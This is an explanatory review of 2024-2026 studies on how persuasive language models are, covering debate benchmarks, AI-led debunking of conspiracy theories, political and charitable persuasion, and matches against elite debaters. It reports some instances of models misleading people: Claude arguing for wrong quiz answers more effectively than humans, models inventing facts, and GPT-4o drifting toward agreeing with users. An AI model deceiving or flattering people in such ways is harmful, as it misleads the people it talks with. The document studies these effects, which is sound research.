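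The negative coefficient for logic and evidence need not contradict the finding that successful comments convey more knowledge, because the two analyses measured different things. Dönmez and Falenska counted one signal at a time, while Freeborn and colleagues estimated the effect of each strategy with the others held constant. A reply that concedes a point and then supplies a fact could raise the figure for knowledge in the first analysis and the figure for concession in the second.

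Granting a point, as in "You're right that a worksheet at nine in the evening teaches nobody anything," shows that the writer has read the post and accepts part of its argument. The models usually open with "I understand your perspective," which concedes nothing and would fit any post on the forum. That opening is closer to empathy, the weaker of the two helpful strategies, and it may not work as well when every reply starts with it.

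### Winning on impression and winning by the rules

Formal rules of debate make it possible to pick a winner without asking an audience. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) built PERSUASIO, a platform based on rules that the argumentation theorist Henry Prakken described in 2006. A debater can make a claim, ask why, give a reason, ask a neutral question, concede or retract. The program records everything each side has committed itself to.

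A debater loses at once by accepting the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. Suppose one side opens with "The health service needs more public money" and the other denies it. If the second debater asks why, the first can answer that waiting lists have doubled. The second may accept this supporting point and keep arguing. If neither debater has lost within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person is taking part, the debate is a draw.

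Robinson and colleagues ran 192 debates on the role of government in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates and three models, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model debated in three versions: a basic one, one that wrote each reply in several specialised steps, and one that also retrieved examples from earlier political debates. In the test of impressions, 3,234 crowdworkers compared four-turn excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, making 9,702 judgements.

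All nine model versions ranked above every student on impression. Under the formal rules, a student ranked first and students took five of the top ten places. GPT-4o with every extra fell from first on impression to thirteenth under the rules, while the basic GPT-4o fell only from third to fourth. One student rose from last on impression to tenth under the rules.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models' fluency exceeds their logical strength, but their full ranking supports a milder conclusion. Under the formal rules, the models' average place fell from 5th to 8th and the students' rose from 16th to about 14th, so the models still did better on average. Eight of the thirteen students finished below every model.

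The formal ranking may also be a poor measure of logic. A model loses when it judges that its own sentence was a concession or a retraction, and no neutral referee checks that judgment. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may concede too easily and others too rarely. A model that post-training has made agreeable could therefore lose with a good case, while one that rarely concedes could draw with a bad case. The rankings could also differ for reasons unrelated to logic, because the formal result covered whole debates and the crowdworkers saw only a few turns.

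The data are also limited. The debates covered only one topic, many pairs of debaters never met, and Mistral's basic version, which ranked second by the rules, never faced a human. Some of the students had to argue for both the political left and the right without being sure how they differ. Robinson and colleagues ran no significance tests, so chance could explain part of the reordering.

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters, who are harder opponents than undergraduates. They held 100 Oxford-style debates, in which each side argues for or against a set motion, and each debate lasted six turns. Five raters read anonymised transcripts, chose a winner and scored both sides on 11 qualities. The model won 51.2% of the time, which over 100 debates is indistinguishable from a tie, and its average score placed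 it 6th of the 21 debaters.

Raters generally scored Llama's arguments higher than those of people with debating experience on clarity, confidence and formality. On most matters of substance, including evidence and originality, they scored the two about the same. Llama's advantage was therefore in presentation. However, the raters may have mistaken polish for substance, and these scores can't rule that out.

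### Does a model understand the debate it wins?

de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, approached the problem by asking whether models can tell a good argument from a bad one. They collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. Five professional annotators, who didn't know that any of the debaters were models, went through the arguments with a list of questions. Did the speaker give reasons? Were the reasons consistent and relevant, and did they make the conclusion more likely? Had the speaker answered the counterarguments?

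In the debates between people and models, the annotators judged 51% of the models' arguments particularly good, compared with 31% of the people's. The human participants weren't professional debaters and had to type their replies, while the model produced finished paragraphs. Even so, this is some of the better evidence that the models' arguments have substance, because the annotators examined the reasons and didn't know who had written them.

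Four other models then answered the same questions about the same debates. On the questions about arguments, the annotators agreed with one another at 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models' agreement with the annotators averaged no more than about 0.3, reaching 0.6 at best and falling to 0 on some questions. The models were also less consistent, choosing a winner that matched their own scores for the arguments 55% of the time on average, compared with 73% for the annotators. They almost never called a draw, though the annotators did so in 24% of debates.

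de Wynter and Yuan conclude that a model can argue convincingly without knowing what it is talking about. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because the models that judged the debates were not the ones that had taken part. De Wynter and Yuan separated them on purpose, so that no model would favour its own text. A model might also follow an argument perfectly well and still apply a scoring guide differently from trained annotators. What the results do show is that the models of the time were unreliable judges of arguments, which is a problem for any study that uses one to grade another.

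An audience's reaction may depend little on the argument itself. In a further test, De Wynter and Yuan turned the transcripts into audio with two similar voices and played them to three groups of listeners. Those who didn't know that AI was involved reported a change of mind 62% of the time, compared with about 34% both for those who knew that at least one speaker might be an AI and for those who knew which one it was. All three groups heard the same words, though each had only five listeners.

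### Are formal rules the right standard?

Formal rules have some advantages over an audience's judgment. They require debaters to answer "Why?", and they keep a record of earlier claims, so debaters can't quietly abandon one when it becomes awkward. A fluent reply that ignores the challenge may impress someone reading a four-turn debate, but a record of commitments shows that the challenge went unanswered.

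The winning condition fits everyday argument less well, because people rarely end one by formally withdrawing their opening claim. On ChangeMyView, a poster can give a delta for a modest revision, which wouldn't decide the winner under Prakken's rules. Someone who gives up a bad claim after hearing a good objection loses under these rules, even though a reasonable person should do the same, because the result doesn't depend on whether the concession was justified.

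Many people also argue to understand a disagreement better or to keep it civil. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an experiment in which people replied to AI-written counterarguments and human coders graded the replies. A high-quality reply was 9 percentage points more likely when the counterargument had a respectful tone, 6 points more likely when it was based on evidence, and 5 points more likely when it showed a willingness to compromise. A counterargument can therefore improve the other person's reasoning without winning the argument, and a record of wins and losses would not show that improvement.

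The annotators' list of questions is probably a better standard for most purposes. It works for a single reply as well as a whole debate, and it doesn't require anyone to concede. People can also apply it consistently. The annotators' agreement was 0.86 about the arguments, but only 0.41 about who had won.

Even this list can't establish that an argument is sound, because none of its questions is about whether the reasons are true. The invented earnings figure would get full marks for relevance and make the case for homework look stronger, so somebody has to look it up. Such checks are needed even when a model is given good sources, since Verma and colleagues found that GPT models still made things up when given the evidence.

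## How far do counterarguments move opinions, and how long does the change last?

Experiments that compare opinions before and after a conversation with a model have found average shifts ranging from almost nothing to about 17 points on a 0–100 scale. The largest shifts were in belief in conspiracy theories, which psychologists often cite as an example of beliefs that evidence can't change.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

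The foundational study is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each response into one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The analysis included only people who rated it at least 50.

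The model then received each person's reasons and rating, with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them to drop the belief. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The control group chatted with the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

Belief fell 16.8 points further in the treated group than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points further in the second. The 20% fall that news reports mention is a proportion of the starting belief, so a rating of 80 would fall to 64, which is still on the believing side of 50. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treated group ended below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

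Costello, Pennycook and Rand followed up with the participants in the first experiment after ten days and again after two months. On average, belief had not detectably risen again. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up, but the effect was still 12.7 points when the researchers assumed that these participants had returned to their original belief. The conversations also slightly lowered belief in conspiracy theories that the model hadn't discussed.

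### A correction and several repeats

In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. As Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had told the journal that their analysis didn't apply the screening rules as the article described. An error in merging code had also added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that a corrected analysis gave results with the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

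In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data. The first experiment now has 748 participants instead of 774, and the main analyses of the two experiments cover 2,044 people, compared with 2,190 in the original abstract. The description of the data still reports a fall of about 20% and an effect that lasts two months. The 16.8- and 12.3-point figures come from the original analysis, so the corrected values may differ a little.

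Repeating the experiment is a better check than reanalysing the same data. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Their independence matters because most of the other repeats involve some of the original researchers.

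*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used the newer GPT-5.2 in its second study and found a fall of 13.1 points compared with an unrelated chat.

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, published by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested the method on much older beliefs. The 1,224 American adults in the study each endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the theory each person had chosen. Belief again fell 13.1 points further than in the control group, though the effect was weaker among the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in the six theories.

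Of the claims that participants made in support of the "Great Replacement" theory, 60% came from one person each, so a leaflet with stock rebuttals would not have addressed most of them.

Rabb and colleagues also asked participants how favourably they viewed Jews. The conversations did not detectably change the average rating, but among the 266 people who started out unfavourable, ratings rose 7.3 points more than in the control group.

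Conspiracy theories about recent events are harder to rebut because investigators have had little time to establish the facts. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about 7 points in each case.

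Nobody appears to have pooled these trials in a meta-analysis. The table below compares their results, all measured against a conversation about something unrelated.

| Experiment | Beliefs | Fall in points | Fall in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs*, first experiment | Any theory the participant named | 16.8 | 1.15 |
| Same paper, second experiment | Any theory the participant named | 12.3 | 0.79 |
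| Same paper, less attentive survey-takers | Any theory the participant named | 11.0 | 0.53 |
| *Just the Facts*, second study | Any theory the participant named | 13.1 | 0.88 |
| Rabb and colleagues | Antisemitic theories | 13.1 | 0.64 |
| *As they unfold*, first experiment | Attempt on Trump's life | 7.0 | 0.38 |
| *As they unfold*, second experiment | Killing of Kirk | 7.5 | 0.37 |

Ratings for established theories typically fall by 11 to 13 points, and the first experiment's 16.8 looks like the high end. The two falls of 13.1 points differ when measured in standard deviations because participants' starting ratings were closer together in *Just the Facts*, which excluded everyone who started below 50.

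Older methods of countering conspiracy beliefs had an average effect of 0.16 SD, according to Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who cite *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis of 273 effects from 56 samples. Conversations with a model look several times as effective, but much of the earlier work tested arguments on people who hadn't been selected for believing the theory, so they had less belief to lose.

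### Candidates and everyday disputes

Shifts in political preference are smaller. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Rand and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), over 2,000 Americans talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the version that referees read reported shifts of 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, more than traditional video advertisements usually achieve. About a third of the effect remained over a month later. The published study also covers elections in Canada and Poland, where the effects may differ in size.

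One referee doubted that a shift of 2 or 3 points would matter in a national election, where voters also hear many competing messages. Another pointed out that someone can move from 100 to 98 and still be a committed supporter, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) studied 50 contested everyday issues, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children with GPS devices. They recruited 266 people and had GPT-4o take the opposite side. One group debated a standard chatbot for at least ten minutes. Another debated a version that knew their age, occupation, general opinions and a one-sentence description of themselves. The control group read a single opposing statement written by the model and could search the web.

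On a five-point scale, ratings changed by an average of 0.75 in the control group, 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one. After adjusting for topic, Jiang and colleagues estimated that debating the standard chatbot added 0.12 to the change and debating the personalised one added 0.18, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero.

The model moved much further. When asked to rate its agreement after the conversation, its answers were 1.20 points from its assigned position in the standard version and 1.46 points in the personalised one. On average it ended closer to neutral. Participants noticed some of this movement but underestimated it. The likely cause is the model's trained tendency to agree with users, which gradually weakened the effect of the instruction to disagree during the debate.

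The finding that people "barely shifted" needs some qualification, because Jiang and colleagues recorded the size of each change but not its direction. If one person moves a step towards the model's position and another moves a step away, the average recorded change is one step, even though their average opinion is the same as before. The control group's 0.75 may therefore include persuasion, hardened opinions and careless answers.

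The experiment was also small. One step on a five-point scale equals 25 points on a 0–100 scale, so the standard chatbot's extra change of 0.12 steps is about 3 points. The margin of error runs from roughly 5 points less to 12 points more change than in the control group.

### Why do the results differ so much?

The control groups probably explain part of the difference. The conspiracy experiments' control groups talked about cats or firefighters, while Jiang and colleagues' control group read an argument against their opinion. *Just the Facts* gives an idea of how much this matters. In its second study, some participants received a single tailored message instead of a conversation, and their belief fell about 10 points further than the control group's. A full conversation lowered it by about 13 points, so the back-and-forth added around 3 points, and the researchers couldn't rule out that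 it added nothing.

That is close to the 3 points in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. If their control group had discussed an unrelated topic, such as cats, debating the model might have looked far more persuasive.

The kind of opinion probably matters too. The claim that the moon landing was staged depends on facts that a model can dispute one by one, whereas support for GPS trackers depends partly on how a parent weighs safety against independence, which facts can't settle. The conspiracy believers' average rating also started at about 81, so it had plenty of room to fall.

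In *Just the Facts*, participants who had often heard arguments against their conspiracy theory moved about as far as those who hadn't, although people who considered those earlier arguments weak moved less. This gives little support to the idea that conspiracy believers are easier to persuade than voters are about Trump because few believers have met a good rebuttal, while voters have already heard everything about him.

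The smaller effects for recent events fit the idea that a model needs facts to work with. But the effects were almost the same for the Kirk and Trump shootings, even though the public knew more about Kirk's killer than about the man who shot at Trump.

The instructions also differed. In the conspiracy experiments, the model's stated goal throughout was to change the person's mind, whereas Jiang and colleagues gave their model an opposing position at the start, and it drifted towards agreement. None of these teams tested conspiracy theories, candidates and everyday disputes with the same design, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

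### How much is left after a month?

The follow-up results seem to conflict. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found no fading over two months, while Rabb and colleagues report that 49% of their effect remained after about five weeks. Among American voters, about a third of the effect remained.

The last two figures come from a different calculation, which uses the size of each person's immediate change to predict how far they are from their starting point at the follow-up. If people who dropped 20 points at first were still 10 points below their starting point a month later, the result would be 50%.

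The effect in the antisemitism experiment looks more durable in the raw averages. Average belief in the debunked group fell from 82.3 to 67.4 and was 70.3 at the follow-up, so the group kept about 80% of its drop. Rabb and colleagues attribute most of the effect's fading to the control group, whose ratings drifted down during the month even though it received no debunking.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues warn that this persistence calculation doesn't measure a causal effect. It includes immediate changes from every source, and anything that influences both the second and the third rating can distort it. Comparing the randomly assigned groups at the follow-up avoids these problems. That comparison still showed an effect on conspiracy beliefs after a month in the antisemitism experiment, but no detectable effect on attitudes to Jews among people whose attitudes were unfavourable at the start.

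A harder test is whether a conversation about one event changes how people interpret the next. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found another gunman on his property. Participants who had talked with the debunking model about the first attempt had about half the odds of saying that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second incident.

In the equivalent test after Kirk's death, the conversations had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, though participants scored about 3 points lower on conspiracy beliefs in general. Costello, Rabb and colleagues call the evidence for such later effects suggestive.

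### Are participants just being agreeable?

Some participants may lower their rating to please the researchers, since it isn't hard to guess which answer a debunking experiment is hoping for.

Rabb and colleagues tested this with a third group, who read only that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. These participants got the same hint about the desired answer but no counterarguments. The conversation lowered belief 9.3 points more than the warning did. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, made a similar comparison with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations again lowered belief more than a bare statement that the claim was wrong.

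Rabb and colleagues conclude that a wish to please can't explain their results. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because several minutes of polite conversation may put more pressure on a person to concede than one sentence does.

*Just the Facts* provides stronger evidence against the idea that people were mainly trying to please. In one version of the experiment, the model told people the theory was false but used no evidence or reasoning to persuade them. The social pressure should have been similar, but belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. In another version, the researchers told participants beforehand that the model would try to change their minds. A desire to please should have made the drop larger, but belief fell by 9.1 points, which was not distinguishable from the standard result.

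The sentence that participants rated often included their own evidence for the theory, so someone could lower their rating because one piece of evidence was wrong and still believe the theory. The researchers also tested the sentence without the evidence and found no detectable difference.

### From ratings to behaviour

Even a sincere answer on a rating scale may predict little about what someone does. Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about behaviour in their second experiment in 2024. After the debunking, participants were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted the conspiracy theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their willingness to join a protest supporting it was low to begin with and did not clearly change.

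These are still statements about what people intend to do. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring behaviour by having participants write mock social media posts, which debunking clearly improved. In the Kirk experiment, debunking had no effect on support for political violence, but support was already only about 12 out of 100 in the control group. One referee of the voter study noted that it did not directly measure behaviour such as turnout or donations.

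### What the averages hide

An average fall of 13 points can leave most people on the side they started on. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, 23.1% of the treated participants who started above the midpoint ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand also put their chatbot on a public website, DebunkBot. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined data from visitors who finished a conversation and let researchers use their data. About 61% became less certain of the theory they had described, 23% didn't change their rating and 17% became more certain. The most common pair of ratings, given by 9% of these visitors, was a certainty of 100 both before and after the conversation.

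These percentages are a rough guide at best. The site has no control group, so some of the 17% might have raised their rating even after a chat about an unrelated topic. Others were probably joking, and 6% of visitors rated their theory at 0 both times, which left the model nothing to debunk. The visitors were also unusually educated and mostly Democrats, and around a third of those who finished withheld their data. Dollman suspects that this group includes the people researchers would most like to study.

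Wardle, Brown and Scales, in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that short-term changes in attitude can't explain how this kind of persuasion works. After reading published transcripts from the 2024 experiments, they list four things that researchers have largely neglected:

- what users think they are talking to
- whether they treat the model as a person, including a naive or gullible one
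- their own theories of how AI works
- how well they can judge claims made by a machine

Someone who thinks the model just repeats the official story has a reason to dismiss everything it writes. Wardle and colleagues also worry that conversations may strengthen the beliefs of people who resist persuasion.

Experiments have partly answered this criticism. *Just the Facts* pooled data from 2,594 people and found larger effects among those who trusted AI more, but belief still fell by almost 11 points among people with fairly low trust. In the 955-person trial described in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the effect also appeared when people thought the AI was human. But a single question about trust is a poor measure of what people think they are talking to.

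Reading the conversations can also reveal problems that a rating scale misses. Dollman tried DebunkBot on the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory and found it friendly but evasive. It made its most convincing point late in the conversation, after Dollman asked for the most damaging piece of evidence against the theory.

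## Do models persuade better than people?

In experiments up to early 2025, language models were on average about as persuasive as people. By 2026 they were more persuasive than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. The models had improved in the meantime, but researchers had also begun to let them write more, which greatly affects how persuasive they are.

### Rough parity in the early experiments

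*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared models with human persuaders. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour (measured as Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples). If opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point, with a margin of error from about 1 point in favour of people to about 2 points in favour of the models.

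The results varied widely, and chance would explain only about a quarter of that variation. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the results depended on the model, the topic, or whether people had a conversation or read a single message. None of these factors had a detectable effect alone, but together they accounted for 82% of the differences between studies. Compared with human persuaders, models did about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages, and they also did better on health than on politics.

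This explanation is fragile because it estimates six numbers from only twelve results. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are more persuasive than GPT-4 once format and topic are held constant, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues themselves warn of overfitting, where a formula matches the quirks of a few data points. The advantage in conversation is more plausible, since a model can respond to the other person's objections.

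Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, had an AI system repeat the review from scratch. It found eight studies and a g of 0.143 in the models' favour, or about 3.6 points with the same SD. But the new review allowed comparisons with any message not written by a model, and one of its eight studies measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them. Taherinezhad and colleagues consider the two reviews broadly similar because their estimates differ by less than 0.20, a generous tolerance given that the effect itself is smaller than that.

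### What the 64.4% figure counts

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven pooled studies, produced a figure that is easy to misread. In the study, 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes, against either GPT-4 or another participant. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The topics were split into three groups by how strongly people tend to feel about them. Combining opponent type, access to personal information and topic group gave 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each.

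GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent without it "64.4% of the time". This figure comes from comparing pairs of participants, one who debated GPT-4 with personal data and one who debated a person without it. It is the share of pairs in which GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent, not the share of debates GPT-4 won. It leaves out pairs in which the two opponents were equally persuasive, and on a five-point scale there may be many such ties.

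The figure matches the study's odds ratio. The odds of agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher with the personalised GPT-4 than with a human, and 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. The margin of error for the odds gives a range of about 56% to 72%. In a simpler analysis, the personalised model moved people 0.36 steps further on the five-point scale than a human opponent did, or 9 points on a 100-point scale.

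Without personal data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a person's, which converts to about 55%, but this result was compatible with no difference. Human debaters did not detectably benefit from the personal data, though they had only three or four minutes per stage to read it and write their arguments.

Salvi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage, while the human debaters could write as much as time allowed. Without personal data, GPT-4 roughly tied with them despite writing less.

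A smaller study set no such limits. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. Participants then discussed the questions on Telegram or read a paragraph on each, and answered again. These are the shares of answers that changed:

| Partner or author | Telegram conversation | Written paragraphs |
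|---|---|---|
| Person | 23.6% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4 bot | 19.2% | 18.4% |

The differences were small enough to be due to chance, and everyone knew whether their partner was a human or a bot. The human partners were asked only to cover all five questions, whereas the bot was instructed to be assertive and use examples. Havin and Kleinman also had no comparison group that skipped the discussion and reading, so some answers might have changed anyway, although people changed their answers more often after a disagreement.

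### Paying people to persuade

A human persuader with nothing to gain may not try very hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore ran a quiz that paid both sides. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. The ten questions had two options each and covered trivia, common illusions and forecasts. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

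People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Human persuaders raised this to 78.0% when they argued for the right answer and lowered it to 62.4% when they argued for the wrong one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it to 82.4% and lowered it to 55.1%. Claude's deceptive arguments lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, almost twice the 7.8-point drop from human deception. Still, quiz takers went along with Claude's wrong answers less than half the time (45.7%, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders).

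Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. At the first question, quiz takers followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than a person, and the gap closed by about one point with each question. Most of that decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop for human persuaders. Studies of a single conversation may therefore overstate a model's advantage when people use it repeatedly and sometimes catch its errors.

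The advantage also depended on the model. In a follow-up, people followed DeepSeek v3 62.6% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from the 59.3% for human persuaders on the same types of question. DeepSeek was still better at misleading them (34.7% versus 28.2%). However, Liu and colleagues took the human figures from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human persuader.

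The human persuaders were ordinary survey participants who typed about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote about 70. The participants had a financial incentive to do well, but that didn't make them skilled persuaders or fast writers.

### Newer models and campaign advertisements

Noels and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 30- to 60-second campaign videos. It covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, and its 5,267 participants were no more persuaded by the model than by the videos.

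A year later, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that newer models were clearly more persuasive than a video. A conversation with one of four models raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect, 22.4 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, 18.8. For the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used the video's effect from the earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants. The resulting estimates were 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the models.

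Format alone can't explain why the models did better this time, because the earlier study also compared a conversation with a short video and found no difference. A conversation does have a clear advantage over a short video, since the chatbot could respond to what the participant typed and the median chatbot wrote 614 words.

### Against people who are good at it

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people selected for their skill. Across four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy before and after chatting with a person or a model, without knowing which. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about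 something unrelated to politics.

The models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, had instructions to persuade by providing information. Their human opponents came from several groups:

- **Laypeople.** These were 132 ordinary survey workers, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth.
- **Tournament winners.** Before the main experiment, 1,154 survey workers competed over four rounds and 9,475 conversations. The 87 who went on to the main experiment were roughly the top tenth of those who had entered.
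- **Elite debaters.** All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and on average they had competed for almost nine years. They had three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours to research the issues.
- **Professional canvassers.** These 19 people worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour.

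The tournament winners and debaters earned more per conversation the closer their effect on opinion came to the models'. They and the canvassers also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows each group's effect on opinion and how much larger the models' effect was, in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
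| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Skill and preparation made people more persuasive, since the debaters' effect was nearly twice that of the laypeople. The debaters had also voted for the issues they expected to argue best. But the models argued the same positions, so an issue with a strong case may have helped the models as well as the debaters.

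Averages could hide a few exceptional individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately, counting coached debaters twice, once before coaching and once after. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the models' average of 13.9 points. The highest was 9.9, for a coached debater. The researchers adjusted each estimate towards the average for that person's group, because someone with 20 conversations can look exceptional by luck. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the models' average, but chance would produce about 16 if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the models.

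Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

Most of this effect had faded by September 2026, when 2,782 participants rated their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The models' effect was still 1.5 points larger.

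### Coaching the debaters and slowing the models

Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back to see whether they could learn from the models that had beaten them, and 43 accepted. Over two four-hour sessions, these debaters practised against the model, read its instructions and saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion. They could also see what the model would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript.

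Afterwards the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The gap between the debaters and the models tested in the same experiment narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling several experiments.) About half of the narrowing seems to come from the models doing slightly worse the second time.

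Slowing the models down made a much larger difference. The debaters typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. In a separate condition, Hackenburg and colleagues delayed each model reply by about 92 seconds and aimed for an average of 51 words.

Models don't reliably obey word limits, so the researchers reset the target each day:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

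E is the desired average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the conversations already collected. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words halfway through, and the desired average is 51. Its new target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words, so that shorter messages in the second half compensate for the long ones in the first. The constrained models averaged 55 words per message.

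Under these limits, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the models'. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12, which fits other evidence that packing more information into a conversation makes it more persuasive.

The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. It also matched the length of messages but not of whole conversations. The constrained models averaged 6.4 exchanges and the coached debaters 4.7, so the models still wrote roughly 350 words per conversation, compared with the debaters' 280. So there is no sign that the models argued better per word than a well-prepared debater. They won because they could write five times as much in almost no time and keep it relevant to what the other person had just typed.

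### Donations to Save the Children

Models that are better than people at changing opinions aren't necessarily better at changing behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI increased petition signing by more than 10 percentage points in some cases, but the conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Participants' sense of having learned something correlated with changes in attitude but not with signing.

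For this reason, the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence, compared with an unrelated conversation.

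Hackenburg and colleagues summarise this as "more than 3x more effective". The difference of 14.7 pence (margin of error 11.3 to 18.1) is well established. The ratio is much less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be as low as 1.5 pence or as high as 11.6. Most of Claude's advantage came from larger gifts. Claude raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did.

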